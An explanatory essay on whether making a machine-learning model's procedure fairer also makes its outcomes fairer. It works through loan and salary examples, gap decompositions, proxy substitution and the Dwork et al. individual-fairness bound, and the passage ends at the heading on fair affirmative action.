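# Does making a model's procedure fairer also make its outcomes fairer?

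## What procedural and distributive fairness mean for a model

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use machine-learning models to score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan or reoffend. Researchers distinguish two kinds of fairness in these models. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a model decides, which requires it to judge similar people in the same way, whatever their group. Distributive fairness is the fairness of the outcomes that the model's decisions produce for different groups. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

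Suppose a woman and a man apply for a loan with the same income, debts and repayment history, and differ only in sex. The bank's model scores her 58 and him 64, and the bank lends at 60 and above. The procedure is clearly at fault. If the bank's engineers repair it so that both applicants score 61, the difference between the share of women and the share of men who get loans may also narrow. But if the women who apply earn less on average than the men, and income weighs heavily in the score, much of that difference may remain.

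The bank needs to know whether a fairer process reliably brings fairer outcomes, because it has to choose what to fix. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* that unfairness can be in the training data, the model's decision process or its outcomes. Engineers have different tools for each. If fixing the process reliably makes the outcomes fairer too, the bank needs only one repair. If it doesn't, someone must decide whether to adjust the outcomes directly, which could mean deliberately scoring the matched man and woman differently.

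### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists studied fair outcomes before fair procedures. Colquitt's 2012 handbook chapter, *Organizational Justice*, starts its history with Adams, who proposed in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with someone else's, and feel fairly treated when the two match. In 1975 the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker turned to procedures in *Procedural Justice*, a book of laboratory experiments on trials. In one experiment, participants faced a hypothetical charge of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. They then held either an "adversary" trial, with opposing lawyers, or an "inquisitorial" one, and gave a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Both participants and observers favoured the adversary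 trial.

In a 1977 review of the book in *Book Review*, Diamond and Zeisel objected that the subjects were college students and that the inquisitorial version was at times a parody of real European courts. These objections are a good reason to doubt that the experiments can rank the two legal systems, but they do less to weaken the more basic idea that people judge a procedure separately from its result.

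Thibaut and Walker explained the preference in terms of control over the presentation of evidence and the final decision. Leventhal, writing in 1980 about how people allocate resources, proposed six criteria, which Tyler lists in *What Is Procedural Justice?*. A fair procedure is consistent, suppresses bias, reaches accurate decisions, allows for correction, represents the people it affects and meets general ethical standards.

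Machine learning has mainly adopted the first of these, consistency, and there is some support for that choice. Tyler reports that four earlier studies found consistency to be the main standard people used, and that the one study to divide it further found consistency across people mattered more than consistency over time. Tyler's own interviews with 652 Chicago citizens about their dealings with the police or the courts complicate this a little. He found seven things that each contributed to a judgment of fairness, including honesty, a chance to state one's case, the correction of errors and the absence of bias, but not consistency. So a model that treats like cases alike has only part of what people seem to want from a fair procedure.

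The distinction between procedural and distributive fairness had reached machine learning by 2016, when *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues) proposed considering whether the decision process is fair, as well as its outcomes. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea and noted that most work on fair models had looked at outcomes. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji consider the machine-learning use of "procedural fairness" narrow and misguided from a legal point of view. Lawyers would examine the whole system around the algorithm, including the rules that bind the decision-maker. The objection has merit, because even if a bank's model is faultless, the bank may give a refused applicant no way to correct a wrong entry in her file. Procedural fairness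 of a model is narrower than procedural justice, and researchers have defined even this narrower idea in three quite different ways.

### Using only acceptable features

The simplest way to judge a model's procedural fairness is to look at its inputs. Some are protected attributes, characteristics such as sex or race that should not disadvantage anyone. Others may be objectionable for different reasons. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues name four considerations: whether the person chose what the input records, how reliably anyone can assess it, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it causally affects the outcome.

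They define the process fairness of a model as the fraction of people who consider every one of its features fair to use. Suppose eight people in ten accept income as an input to a loan decision and seven accept postcode, but only six accept both. A model that uses only these two features has a process fairness of 0.6. Adding another feature can lower that figure but never raise it.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 200 online workers about each feature in data on criminal reoffending, and did the same for data on police stops in New York. Each worker answered three questions about a feature: whether it was fair to use, whether it would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair to use if it made one group more likely than another to be falsely flagged as high-risk. The last question asks people to weigh an effect on outcomes, so even this measure of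 procedural fairness is not fully separate from distributive fairness.

A bigger problem is that a list of inputs reveals little about how the model uses them. If a bank removes sex from the inputs, the model may still respond to it through a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode may about race. Conversely, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* that a model with a protected attribute among its inputs does not necessarily reason unfairly, because it may not use the attribute prejudicially.

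### Giving similar people similar outputs

The next definition ignores the inputs and compares people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat two people alike if they are alike for the task at hand. This is individual fairness, and it depends on a similarity metric: a rule that gives the distance between any two people, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for very dissimilar. The requirement is then

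D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the model gives x each possible decision, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no loan decision, one standard choice of D is just the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 65% and 75%.

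The two applicants in the opening example are a matched pair, meaning two people, real or constructed, who are alike except for the protected attribute. If the metric ignores sex, the distance between them is 0, so their chances must be equal.

Many models can satisfy the definition. A bank that gave every applicant the same chance of a loan would satisfy it, and Dwork and colleagues expect a bank to choose the compliant model that best serves its business. Most of the moral judgment lies in choosing the metric. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organization proposing it. Lenders already have a rough metric in the credit score. A metric can also include a deliberate adjustment, as when some college admissions offices, they note, add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Because someone has to decide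 which people count as similar, two auditors with different metrics can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Researchers disagree about whether individual fairness is distributive or procedural, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues classify it as distributive, as do Wang and colleagues in 2026, because it compares outputs. It can also be called procedural because it constrains how a model treats one person relative to another and sets no target for what any group receives. It is also close to the consistency across people that Tyler described. Individual fairness should count as procedural when the question is whether even-handed treatment leads to even group results.

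### Giving similar people similar reasons

A model can give two applicants the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group and who both get a loan. The model has counted debt more heavily against one and income more generously in favour of the other. Checking only the decisions would not reveal this unequal treatment.

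Wang and colleagues (2026) define a model as procedurally fair if similar people get similar decision processes, and as fair between groups if that holds for similar people from different groups. Nobody can read a decision process directly from a large model, so Wang and colleagues use feature attribution scores as a stand-in. Each score measures how much one input feature contributed to one decision.

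The best-known method is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, and divides the difference between that and one person's prediction among the features. If the model adds up weighted inputs and the inputs are independent of each other, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose a loan score is 20, plus 0.8 for each thousand of income, minus 1 for each thousand of debt. The average applicant earns 50 thousand and owes 10 thousand, so the base value is 50. An applicant who earns 60 thousand and owes 15 thousand scores 53. Her income contributes 0.8 × 10 = +8 and her debt contributes −1 × 5 = −5, which add up to the 3-point difference between her score and the base value.

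The attributions always add up to the prediction in this way, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. So two people with identical attributions have identical scores, but people with the same score can have different attributions, because different contributions can have the same sum.

If a model gives extra points for having both high income and low debt, the credit each feature gets depends on which one the analyst reveals first. Suppose the base value is 50, knowing only an applicant's income raises the expected score to 58, knowing only her debt raises it to 54, and knowing both raises it to 70. Revealing income first gives income 8 points and debt 12, while revealing debt first gives income 16 and debt 4. SHAP averages over all the orders, so income gets 12 and debt gets 8, which still add up to the full 20.

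SHAP values depend on how the analyst fills in missing features, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the values are unique only once the analyst has made that choice. The choice can change whether a model's procedure looks fair. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, at 0.8 points per thousand, with sex listed as an input of zero weight. Half the applicants are men, who earn 55 thousand on average, and half are women, who earn 45 thousand on average. A man and a woman who both earn 50 thousand get the same score. If the analyst fills in missing features from the whole pool of applicants, sex contributes nothing for either of them, and their explanations are identical. If the analyst instead conditions on the known features, as Lundberg and Lee's definition does before they simplify it for computation, then learning that an applicant is a woman lowers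 her expected income and so her expected score. Averaged over the orders in which the features can be revealed, her contributions are −2 for sex and +2 for income, and his are the reverse. The pair then get different explanations for the same score, even though the model never used sex.

Wang and colleagues pair a person from one group with the nearest person in the other, then compare the two groups' attributions over many such pairs. This is a further approximation, because the nearest person is seldom an exact match.

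### What the groups receive

Distributive fairness also has many measures, but two are used most. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The equalized odds gap is the difference between their error rates among people with the same true outcome. These invented counts for a loan model show how the two gaps can differ.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
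| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would repay, and approved | 30 | 48 |
| Would default | 60 | 40 |
| Would default, and approved | 9 | 8 |
| All approved | 39 | 56 |

The bank approves 39% of women and 56% of men, so the demographic parity gap is 17 percentage points. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 75% of the women and 80% of the men. Among those who would default, it approves 15% of the women and 20% of the men. Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the equalized odds gap as the average of these two differences, which is 5 points. They treat a model as distributively fair when the gap is under 10 points, a convention from a software toolkit. By that rule, this model is unfair on demographic parity and fair on equalized odds.

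The measures give different results because they treat the true outcome differently. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which allows decisions to depend on group membership only through the true outcome. A perfect forecaster always satisfies this criterion. Here, it would approve 40 women and 60 men, leaving an equalized odds gap of zero but widening the demographic parity gap to 20 points.

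That leniency is justified only to the extent that the recorded outcomes are accurate. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its files may reflect the habits of past loan officers. Training data are biased when they favour one group before anyone fits a model to them. Wang and colleagues measure this bias by applying demographic parity to the recorded outcomes. In Adult, a widely used set of census records on income, the gap between men and women is 19.5 percentage points. This measure doesn't separate the effects of past mistreatment from other differences between the groups. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model can reproduce them exactly and have an equalized odds gap of zero.

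Three notions of a fair procedure and two group gaps make six pairings, and someone who tests one learns little about the others. A study of procedural and distributive fairness might drop an unpopular feature and compare approval rates, or it might train a model to give matched pairs the same reasons and compare error rates. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who found that the two kinds of fairness went together on their data, used surveys to score feature lists and error rates to score outcomes, while the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues compares attributions with approval rates. Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, considered five algorithmic criteria on both dimensions and warned firms against a one-size-fits-all choice among them. Two results on whether fairer procedures bring fairer outcomes may only appear to agree or conflict, and readers need to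 know what each paper measured to tell whether they really do.

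## How a gap between groups arises from unequal treatment and unequal circumstances

A bank can approve two groups at different rates because it judges similar applicants differently, because the applicants differ, or for both reasons. Demographers and economists developed a way to divide such a gap between these two causes while studying death rates and wages. Their method gives the size of the demographic parity gap that would remain if the procedure treated similar applicants alike.

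### Dividing a gap in two

Suppose income is the only thing that matters for a loan, and every applicant's income is either high or low. In group A 60% have a high income, and in group B 40% do. The bank's model approves 90% of high earners and 40% of low earners in group A, but only 80% and 30% in group B. Overall it approves 70% of group A (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40) and 50% of group B (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30), so the demographic parity gap is 20 points.

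The treatment component is the part of the gap that comes from judging matched people differently. At each income level, applicants in group A have a 10-point advantage over applicants in group B. The component is the sum of these advantages, each weighted by the average of the two groups' shares at that level. Both averages are 50%, so it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points.

The composition component is the part of the gap that comes from differences in the groups' features. The share of high earners is 20 percentage points higher in group A than in group B, and the share of low earners is 20 points lower. Averaged over the two groups, the model approves 85% of high earners and 35% of low earners. The composition component is therefore 0.2 × 85 − 0.2 × 35 = 10 points, the other half of the gap.

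In general,

gap = Σₖ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(pₖ − qₖ) + Σₖ ½(pₖ + qₖ)(aₖ − bₖ),

where aₖ and bₖ are the shares of groups A and B at income level k, and pₖ and qₖ are the rates at which the model approves them. The first sum is the treatment component and the second is the composition component. They always add up to the whole gap, because the cross terms cancel when one multiplies out the brackets. An equalized odds gap splits in the same way if one counts only the applicants who would repay, and then only those who would default.

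Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace this formula to the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 paper *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates was due to their ages. Two economists studying wages later arrived at much the same idea without knowing her work. Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, compared white men with black men and with white women, and Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, compared men with women. Both fitted a separate regression for each group, so the groups could differ both in their characteristics and in how much each characteristic was worth. Their method gives the same answers as Kitagawa's when the outcome is yes or no, the features are categories and the regression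 is an ordinary linear one, as in the loan example. Many researchers now call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

### What a consistent rule does to the gap

Now suppose the bank changes its procedure and approves 85% of high earners and 35% of low earners in both groups. It then approves 65% of group A and 55% of group B. Removing the treatment component has cut the gap from 20 points to 10, so in this case a fairer procedure has also made the outcomes fairer.

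If the original model had instead favoured group B, approving 80% and 30% in group A and 90% and 40% in group B, it would have approved 60% of each group. An auditor who checked only the group rates would have found nothing wrong, yet the same repair would create a 10-point gap.

| | Model favours A | Model favours B | Same rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners approved, group A | 90% | 80% | 85% |
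| Low earners approved, group A | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| High earners approved, group B | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Low earners approved, group B | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| All approved, group A | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| All approved, group B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Gap (A minus B) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment component | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Composition component | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This is the basic counterexample to the idea that a fairer procedure always brings fairer outcomes. The model that favours B has two faults, if the difference in incomes counts as one, and they happen to cancel. Wang, Huang and colleagues have also produced such a cancellation by experiment.

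If the composition component stays fixed, removing the treatment component always narrows the gap when both components favour the same group. When they favour different groups, removing it narrows the gap only if it is more than twice as large as the composition component, and widens the gap if it is less than twice as large. For instance, if the treatment component is −30 and the composition component is 10, removing the treatment component turns a 20-point gap in favour of B into a 10-point gap in favour of A. So a bank can't know whether a repair will narrow its gap until it knows which group the unfair treatment helped.

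The composition component can change, though, because it depends on which consistent rule the model follows. Any consistent rule in this example leaves a gap of 0.2 times the difference between the approval rates for high and low earners. A rule that approved every high earner and no low earner would be consistent, but its gap would be 20 points, as large as the unfair model's. A rule that approved 60% of applicants at every income level would have no gap, but it would ignore income. If engineers retrain a model to be consistent and the retraining also makes it depend more on income, the gap may not shrink.

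### Which rates to use as the yardstick

The components came out evenly above partly because group A's advantage was the same 10 points at both income levels. If the model that favours A approved 60% of group B's high earners instead of 80%, it would approve 42% of group B overall, and the gap would be 28 points. At group A's approval rates, the difference in incomes accounts for 0.2 × (90 − 40) = 10 points of that gap. At group B's rates, it accounts for 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 6 points. Kitagawa's averages give 8, and she also offered a version with a third component for the overlap. Other analysts weight the two groups by size or use the coefficients from one regression on everyone, according to *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026).

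The choice of reference group can change the sign of a component of the gap as well as its size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared the hospital deaths of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission raised the men's death rate by 2.1 points. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, though that figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers repeated the comparison on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only two. With a pretrained transformer, at least one changed sign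 in 76 subsets, significantly so in 19. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report the results for both references.

This is a serious problem for anyone explaining death rates, since neither hospital population is an obvious choice of standard. It matters less to a bank repairing a model, because the bank can choose which group's rates to apply to everyone. If it chooses group A's rates, the remaining gap will be 10 points, and if it chooses group B's, the gap will be 6. The composition component, calculated at the rates the bank chooses, equals the gap that will remain.

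A bank can also measure the difference in treatment directly, by running its model twice on the same applicant and changing only the group. An economist studying wages must instead estimate each employer's hidden rule from noisy data. Partly because algorithms can be tested this way, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that they can make discrimination far easier to detect. The test works only if the model takes the protected attribute as an input, and many banks would remove that input.

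### Deleting the protected attribute

If engineers delete the attribute to remove the treatment component and then retrain the model, training shifts some of the attribute's weight to proxies. A regression with two inputs is enough to show this effect, called proxy substitution.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, imagines a society in which employers set monthly salaries by the rule

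salary = 1000 + 100 × education − 500 × immigrant,

where education is in years and "immigrant" is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. A data scientist wants to build a salary recommender from ten people's records. The five immigrants have 4 years of education on average and the five natives have 6.6. She believes salaries should depend only on education, so she leaves ethnicity out, and the best-fitting line is

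salary = 602 + 128 × education.

A year of education is now worth 128 instead of 100. Because immigrants in the data have less education, the regression can recover part of the penalty on immigrants by penalising low education more heavily. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The coefficient on education shifts by

Δ = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x),

where β is the true coefficient on the omitted attribute s, and x is education. In these data β is −500, the covariance is −0.65 and the variance is 11.61, which gives the shift of 28. More data would not remove it.

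In the original salaries, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, of which 500 is the penalty and 260 (2.6 years at 100 a year) is education. The new model removes most of the penalty, but 73 of the 500 remains through education, so its recommended salaries differ by 333. In a linear regression, the fraction that remains equals the squared correlation between the feature and the protected attribute, about 0.15 here. With many features, it equals the share of the variation in group membership that they jointly explain. If a bank's inputs explain 90% of that variation, 450 of a 500 penalty will remain.

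Žliobaitė concludes that deletion is "likely to amplify discrimination". That is true compared with a model that weights education correctly, which would have a gap of 260, but deletion reduces the gap by more than half compared with the salaries people were actually paid. The size of the reduction depends on how good the proxies are.

The new model is also consistent, in that it recommends the same salary for any two people with the same education. The 73 points that came back have moved from the treatment component to the composition component, so an auditor who compared immigrants with equally educated natives would miss them. Some natives also lose out, such as those with one year of education, for whom the model recommends 730 instead of the 1,100 they would get under the true rule.

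Žliobaitė's remedy is to fit the regression with ethnicity included, so that education gets its proper weight of 100, and then replace the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. If the constant is the average penalty, the rule becomes 750 + 100 × education, and the gap is 260. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had proposed a framework of this kind for settings where the law bans attributes such as race but not correlated ones such as zip codes or credit scores. They argue that it can eliminate proxy effects while keeping predictions more accurate than banning the correlated features would. The drawback is that the bank has to collect and use the protected attribute to stop its model from reconstructing it.

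The same comparison works as a test for proxies. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) fit a regression with and without the protected attribute and measure how much the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes. In the salary example it falls from 128 to 100, a change of 22%, which is above the 10% they treat as substantial. They applied the test to the premiums that 34 Illinois car insurers quoted in 923 zip codes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The quotes averaged $482 where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. After adjusting for local insurance losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, they found that every insurer still charged more in the minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year.

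The finding on proxies depended on how Huang and Hooker calculated the uncertainty. The usual formula overstates it by treating the two regressions as independent, although both use the same quotes. They would have flagged no insurer with that formula, but flagged 16 with a corrected one. They present the result as an illustration of the method because they had data on areas, not on individual customers.

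A model substitutes other inputs for a protected attribute only if the attribute is connected with the outcome the model predicts and another input correlates with the attribute. Both conditions are usually met. Race and sex help to predict many of the outcomes that banks and employers care about, as Hellman (2025) points out in *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, although courts sometimes defend bans on using them by calling them irrelevant. The substitution can also happen without anyone intending it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that some definitions of proxy discrimination rest on statistical dependence, others on causal effects or intentions. Under a definition that required intent, the data scientist in the salary example would not have committed it.

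### Learning from biased records

In that example, the prejudice entered through the target, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The recommender learned from salaries that employers had set unfairly. A biased target can do a lot of harm even when the model applies the same rule to everyone.

Suppose 90% of borrowers in each group repay their loans, but the bank's staff have recorded some late payers in group B as defaulters while overlooking late payments in group A. The recorded repayment rate is therefore 90% for group A and 70% for group B. Engineers train a model on these records, leaving out group membership and using only the branch where each person applied. The North and South branches are the same size, but group A makes up 80% of North's customers and group B makes up 80% of South's. The recorded repayment rate is 86% at North (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70) and 74% at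 South, and the model gives every applicant their branch's rate.

The bank lends to anyone who scores 80 or more. It therefore approves everyone at North and nobody at South, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. This is a gap of 60 percentage points, even though the two groups are equally likely to repay. The model treats any two people at the same branch identically, so the treatment component within each branch is zero.

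The squared correlation between branch and group is 0.36, so the average scores of the two groups differ by only 36% of the 20-point bias in the records, or 7.2 points. This difference led to a gap in approvals because the cutoff happened to fall between the two branches' scores. With a cutoff of 70, the same model would have approved everyone, leaving no gap.

This model is already consistent, so making its procedure more consistent can't repair it. The bank has to correct the records or train the model on an outcome that its staff's habits have not distorted. Even if no clerk is prejudiced, engineers can introduce bias by training a model to predict something other than what they care about. One health-care algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

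Huang and Hooker describe a 2025 study of microloans in which Hu and colleagues trained algorithms on the decisions of biased human evaluators. Even algorithms with no fairness correction were somewhat less biased than the decisions they learned from, and removing the bias from the training data improved fairness further. One reason for the partial reduction, suggested by the salary regression, is that a model that isn't given a borrower's group can copy a lender's bias only as far as its other inputs act as proxies for the group.

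### When the circumstances are themselves unjust

Someone might object that this arithmetic understates the bank's responsibility. Group B may have lower incomes because employers discriminated against its members, or because banks refused to lend to their parents, and calling that part of the gap "composition" makes it sound natural. The usual terms in economics are worse. Economists call the composition component "explained" and the other part "unexplained" (*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, 2017), and readers can easily take "explained" to mean "justified".

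The objection is correct, and it had already come up when Oaxaca and Blinder developed the method. Oaxaca interpreted the part of the gap due to different coefficients as the effect of discrimination, which treats differences in characteristics as separate from discrimination. Blinder fitted two kinds of wage equation. One included characteristics such as schooling and occupation, which discrimination may already have shaped, and the other relied on earlier circumstances such as family background. The two had very different implications. Using both, he attributed 70% of the race gap and all of the sex gap to "discrimination of various sorts".

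A treatment component doesn't prove that the bank is to blame either. If an auditor leaves out something relevant to the decision, such as debts, and the groups differ in it, the difference will look like unequal treatment. In the Illinois insurers' dispute, the industry similarly objected that average losses in an area are a poor guide to any one company's risks, so some of what looked like unequal treatment might be a difference in risk. Controlling for too much can instead hide unequal treatment, which *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls included-variable bias. Its example is the zip code, which may be a legitimate input or a stand-in for race. In the loan example with two branches, an auditor who controls for branch finds a treatment component of zero, and one who doesn't finds 60 points.

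*The Correlated Proxy Problem (2025)* proposes controlling only for how far people meet the criteria for selection. For a loan, that would mean controlling for the applicant's actual ability to repay but not for the branch. This seems right, but it requires a trustworthy measure of ability to repay, which the bank in the example didn't have. It also doesn't specify what the criteria should be. In one established approach, the analyst adjusts only for a subset of characteristics, chosen according to "notions of equity and the social contract" (*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, 2024). Two auditors with different politics could therefore split the same gap differently without either making an arithmetic error.

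So the split can't show who caused a gap. Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions "do not answer any causal question by design", according to *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023). For example, a 10-point composition component doesn't mean that the gap would shrink by 10 points if group B's incomes rose to match group A's, because the bank might respond by changing its rule. The split does show how large a gap will remain if the same people apply and the bank applies one rule to all of them, which is the narrower question the bank faces when it repairs its model.

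A bank that considers the remaining gap unjust has to do more than treat like applicants alike. In the first example, suppose it keeps approving 85% of high earners and 35% of low earners in group A, which is 65% of the group overall. It could also approve 65% of group B by approving 95% of that group's high earners and 45% of its low earners. Each applicant in group B would then have a chance of approval 10 percentage points higher than an applicant in group A at the same income level. Or the bank could keep one rule for everyone and make it depend less on income, but it would then lend to more people who are less likely to repay.

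## Theorems on treating similar people similarly

In the income example, the two groups' shares of high earners differ by 20 points, so any bank that treats equal earners equally has a gap of at most 20 points. Dwork and colleagues proved a general version of this limit in the paper that introduced individual fairness. For any set of features and any similarity metric, their theorem gives an upper bound on the gap an individually fair model can have.

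### The condition

Individual fairness requires that two people's chances of approval differ by no more than the distance between them. This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes.

The requirement to treat similar people similarly applies to chances because a plain yes-or-no rule will usually break it. If the bank lends to everyone who scores 60 or more, applicants who score 59.9 and 60 are almost alike, but only the second gets a loan. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove that any rule that sorts people directly into separate decisions will treat some pair of very similar people differently. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the model randomize its decisions, so the two applicants might have a 49.9% and a 50% chance of a loan.

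The bank can find the compliant model with the lowest expected loss by solving a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Each person's chance is an unknown, and there is one inequality for each pair of people.

### The largest possible gap

The theorem uses the earthmover distance between two groups. This measure treats one group as piles of earth and the other as holes with the same total volume, each placed where the group's members sit under the similarity metric. The distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where moving a share of the earth takes work equal to that share times the distance it travels.

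If the groups are the same size, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other. Suppose three people in group A score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, three people in group B score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. Pairing them in order of score gives distances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.1. Pairing the 0.9 with the 0.3, the 0.6 with the 0.5 and the 0.3 with the 0.7 gives an average of 0.37. No pairing gives an average below 0.1, so the earthmover distance is 0.1.

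Dwork and colleagues prove that the demographic parity gap of an individually fair model can't exceed the earthmover distance between the groups. If the members of the two groups are paired up, the chances of approval within each pair differ by at most the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups is the average of these differences, so it is at most the average distance within pairs. That holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that smallest average is the earthmover distance.

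They also prove that the limit is exact as long as no two people are more than 1 apart, meaning that some individually fair model has a gap of exactly that size. Finding the largest gap means choosing a chance for each person, and finding the pairing with the smallest average distance means choosing how much earth to move between each pair of places. These two problems are dual linear programs, so by a standard theorem their best values are equal. Because distances are capped at 1, setting the lowest chance to 0 keeps the highest at or below 1, so the chances are valid probabilities. In the example, a bank that approves each person with a probability equal to their score approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so its gap reaches the limit of 10 points.

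Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.7 and everyone in group B scores 0.5. Each person in A is then 0.2 away from each person in B, so the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 20 points. If a regulator decided that score differences matter more and multiplied all the distances by five, the groups would be 1 apart, and the bank could approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B without breaking the condition. A regulator therefore has to choose the metric's scale as carefully as its features, since a ranking of who is more similar to whom would not limit the gap in approval rates.

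The theorem limits how large the bank's gap can be once the model is individually fair, whatever the gap was before, so it resolves the bank's question only in part. If the earthmover distance is 0.2, the limit is 20 points. A gap that is now 35 points would have to fall by at least 15, but a gap that is now 5 points could rise to 20.

Two groups can have the same average score and still be far apart. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but the earthmover distance between them is 0.3. A lender that earns most from middling borrowers, who pay late but do pay, could give people who score 0.5 a 30% chance of a loan and people who score 0.2 or 0.8 no chance. This rule is individually fair, but group A's approval rate is 30 points higher than group B's.

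If the metric ignores group membership, the treatment component disappears and the earthmover distance limits the composition component. But few banks would lend by lottery. If a bank instead makes its scores meet the condition and then applies a cutoff, the limit applies only to the difference in average scores, not to the approval gap. In the example of the two branches, a 7.2-point difference in average scores became a 60-point approval gap.

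### When the prediction must also be right

Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, seem to derive equal group outcomes from a condition on individuals without assuming that the groups are close. Their condition compares each person with counterparts who have the same features but a different protected attribute. The model must predict the person's own outcome correctly, and its prediction for each counterpart may differ from that outcome by at most a constant multiple of the distance between the two. In a stricter version, the predictions for the person and all the counterparts must equal the person's true outcome. Li and colleagues prove that a model meeting the stricter version has equal approval rates and equal error rates across groups.

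But they calculate these rates over the real people and their counterparts together. Suppose that in the income example all high earners repay, all low earners default, and the model predicts this perfectly. It approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. Adding a counterpart for everyone gives 200 people in each group, including 100 high earners, so the approval rate is 50% in both. This removes the composition component from the calculated rates, but the actual applicants still face a gap of 20 points.

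For the looser version, Li and colleagues prove that the average difference between the predictions for a person and their counterpart is at most K times the average distance between the two. This result does not limit the gap between groups whose features differ.

### Equal rates can hide arbitrary treatment

The converse doesn't hold, because a model can satisfy demographic parity without treating similar people similarly. A college could admit half the applicants from each group, choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B. The demographic parity gap would be zero, but a strong applicant from group B could lose a place to a weak one.

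Dwork and colleagues describe worse cases, such as an employer who deliberately interviews unqualified minority candidates so that their failure appears to justify turning others away later. They report that something milder apparently happens at firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews but take less care that the best ones do. Harm can also occur without malice. Suppose that in one culture the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another the pattern is reversed. An employer who recruits from finance and ignores group membership will choose the wrong people from the first culture, even if it hires the same proportion of each group. Equal rates for a group also don't guarantee equal rates for its subgroups. An advertiser could reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else and still single out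 those who have AIDS.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, reply that careless and malicious selection largely disappear if the decision-maker must equalise rates while keeping its predictions as accurate as possible. A college under that rule would have to vet applicants from both groups. This seems a good answer where an auditor can enforce the rule, but it doesn't address subgroups.

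### Fair affirmative action

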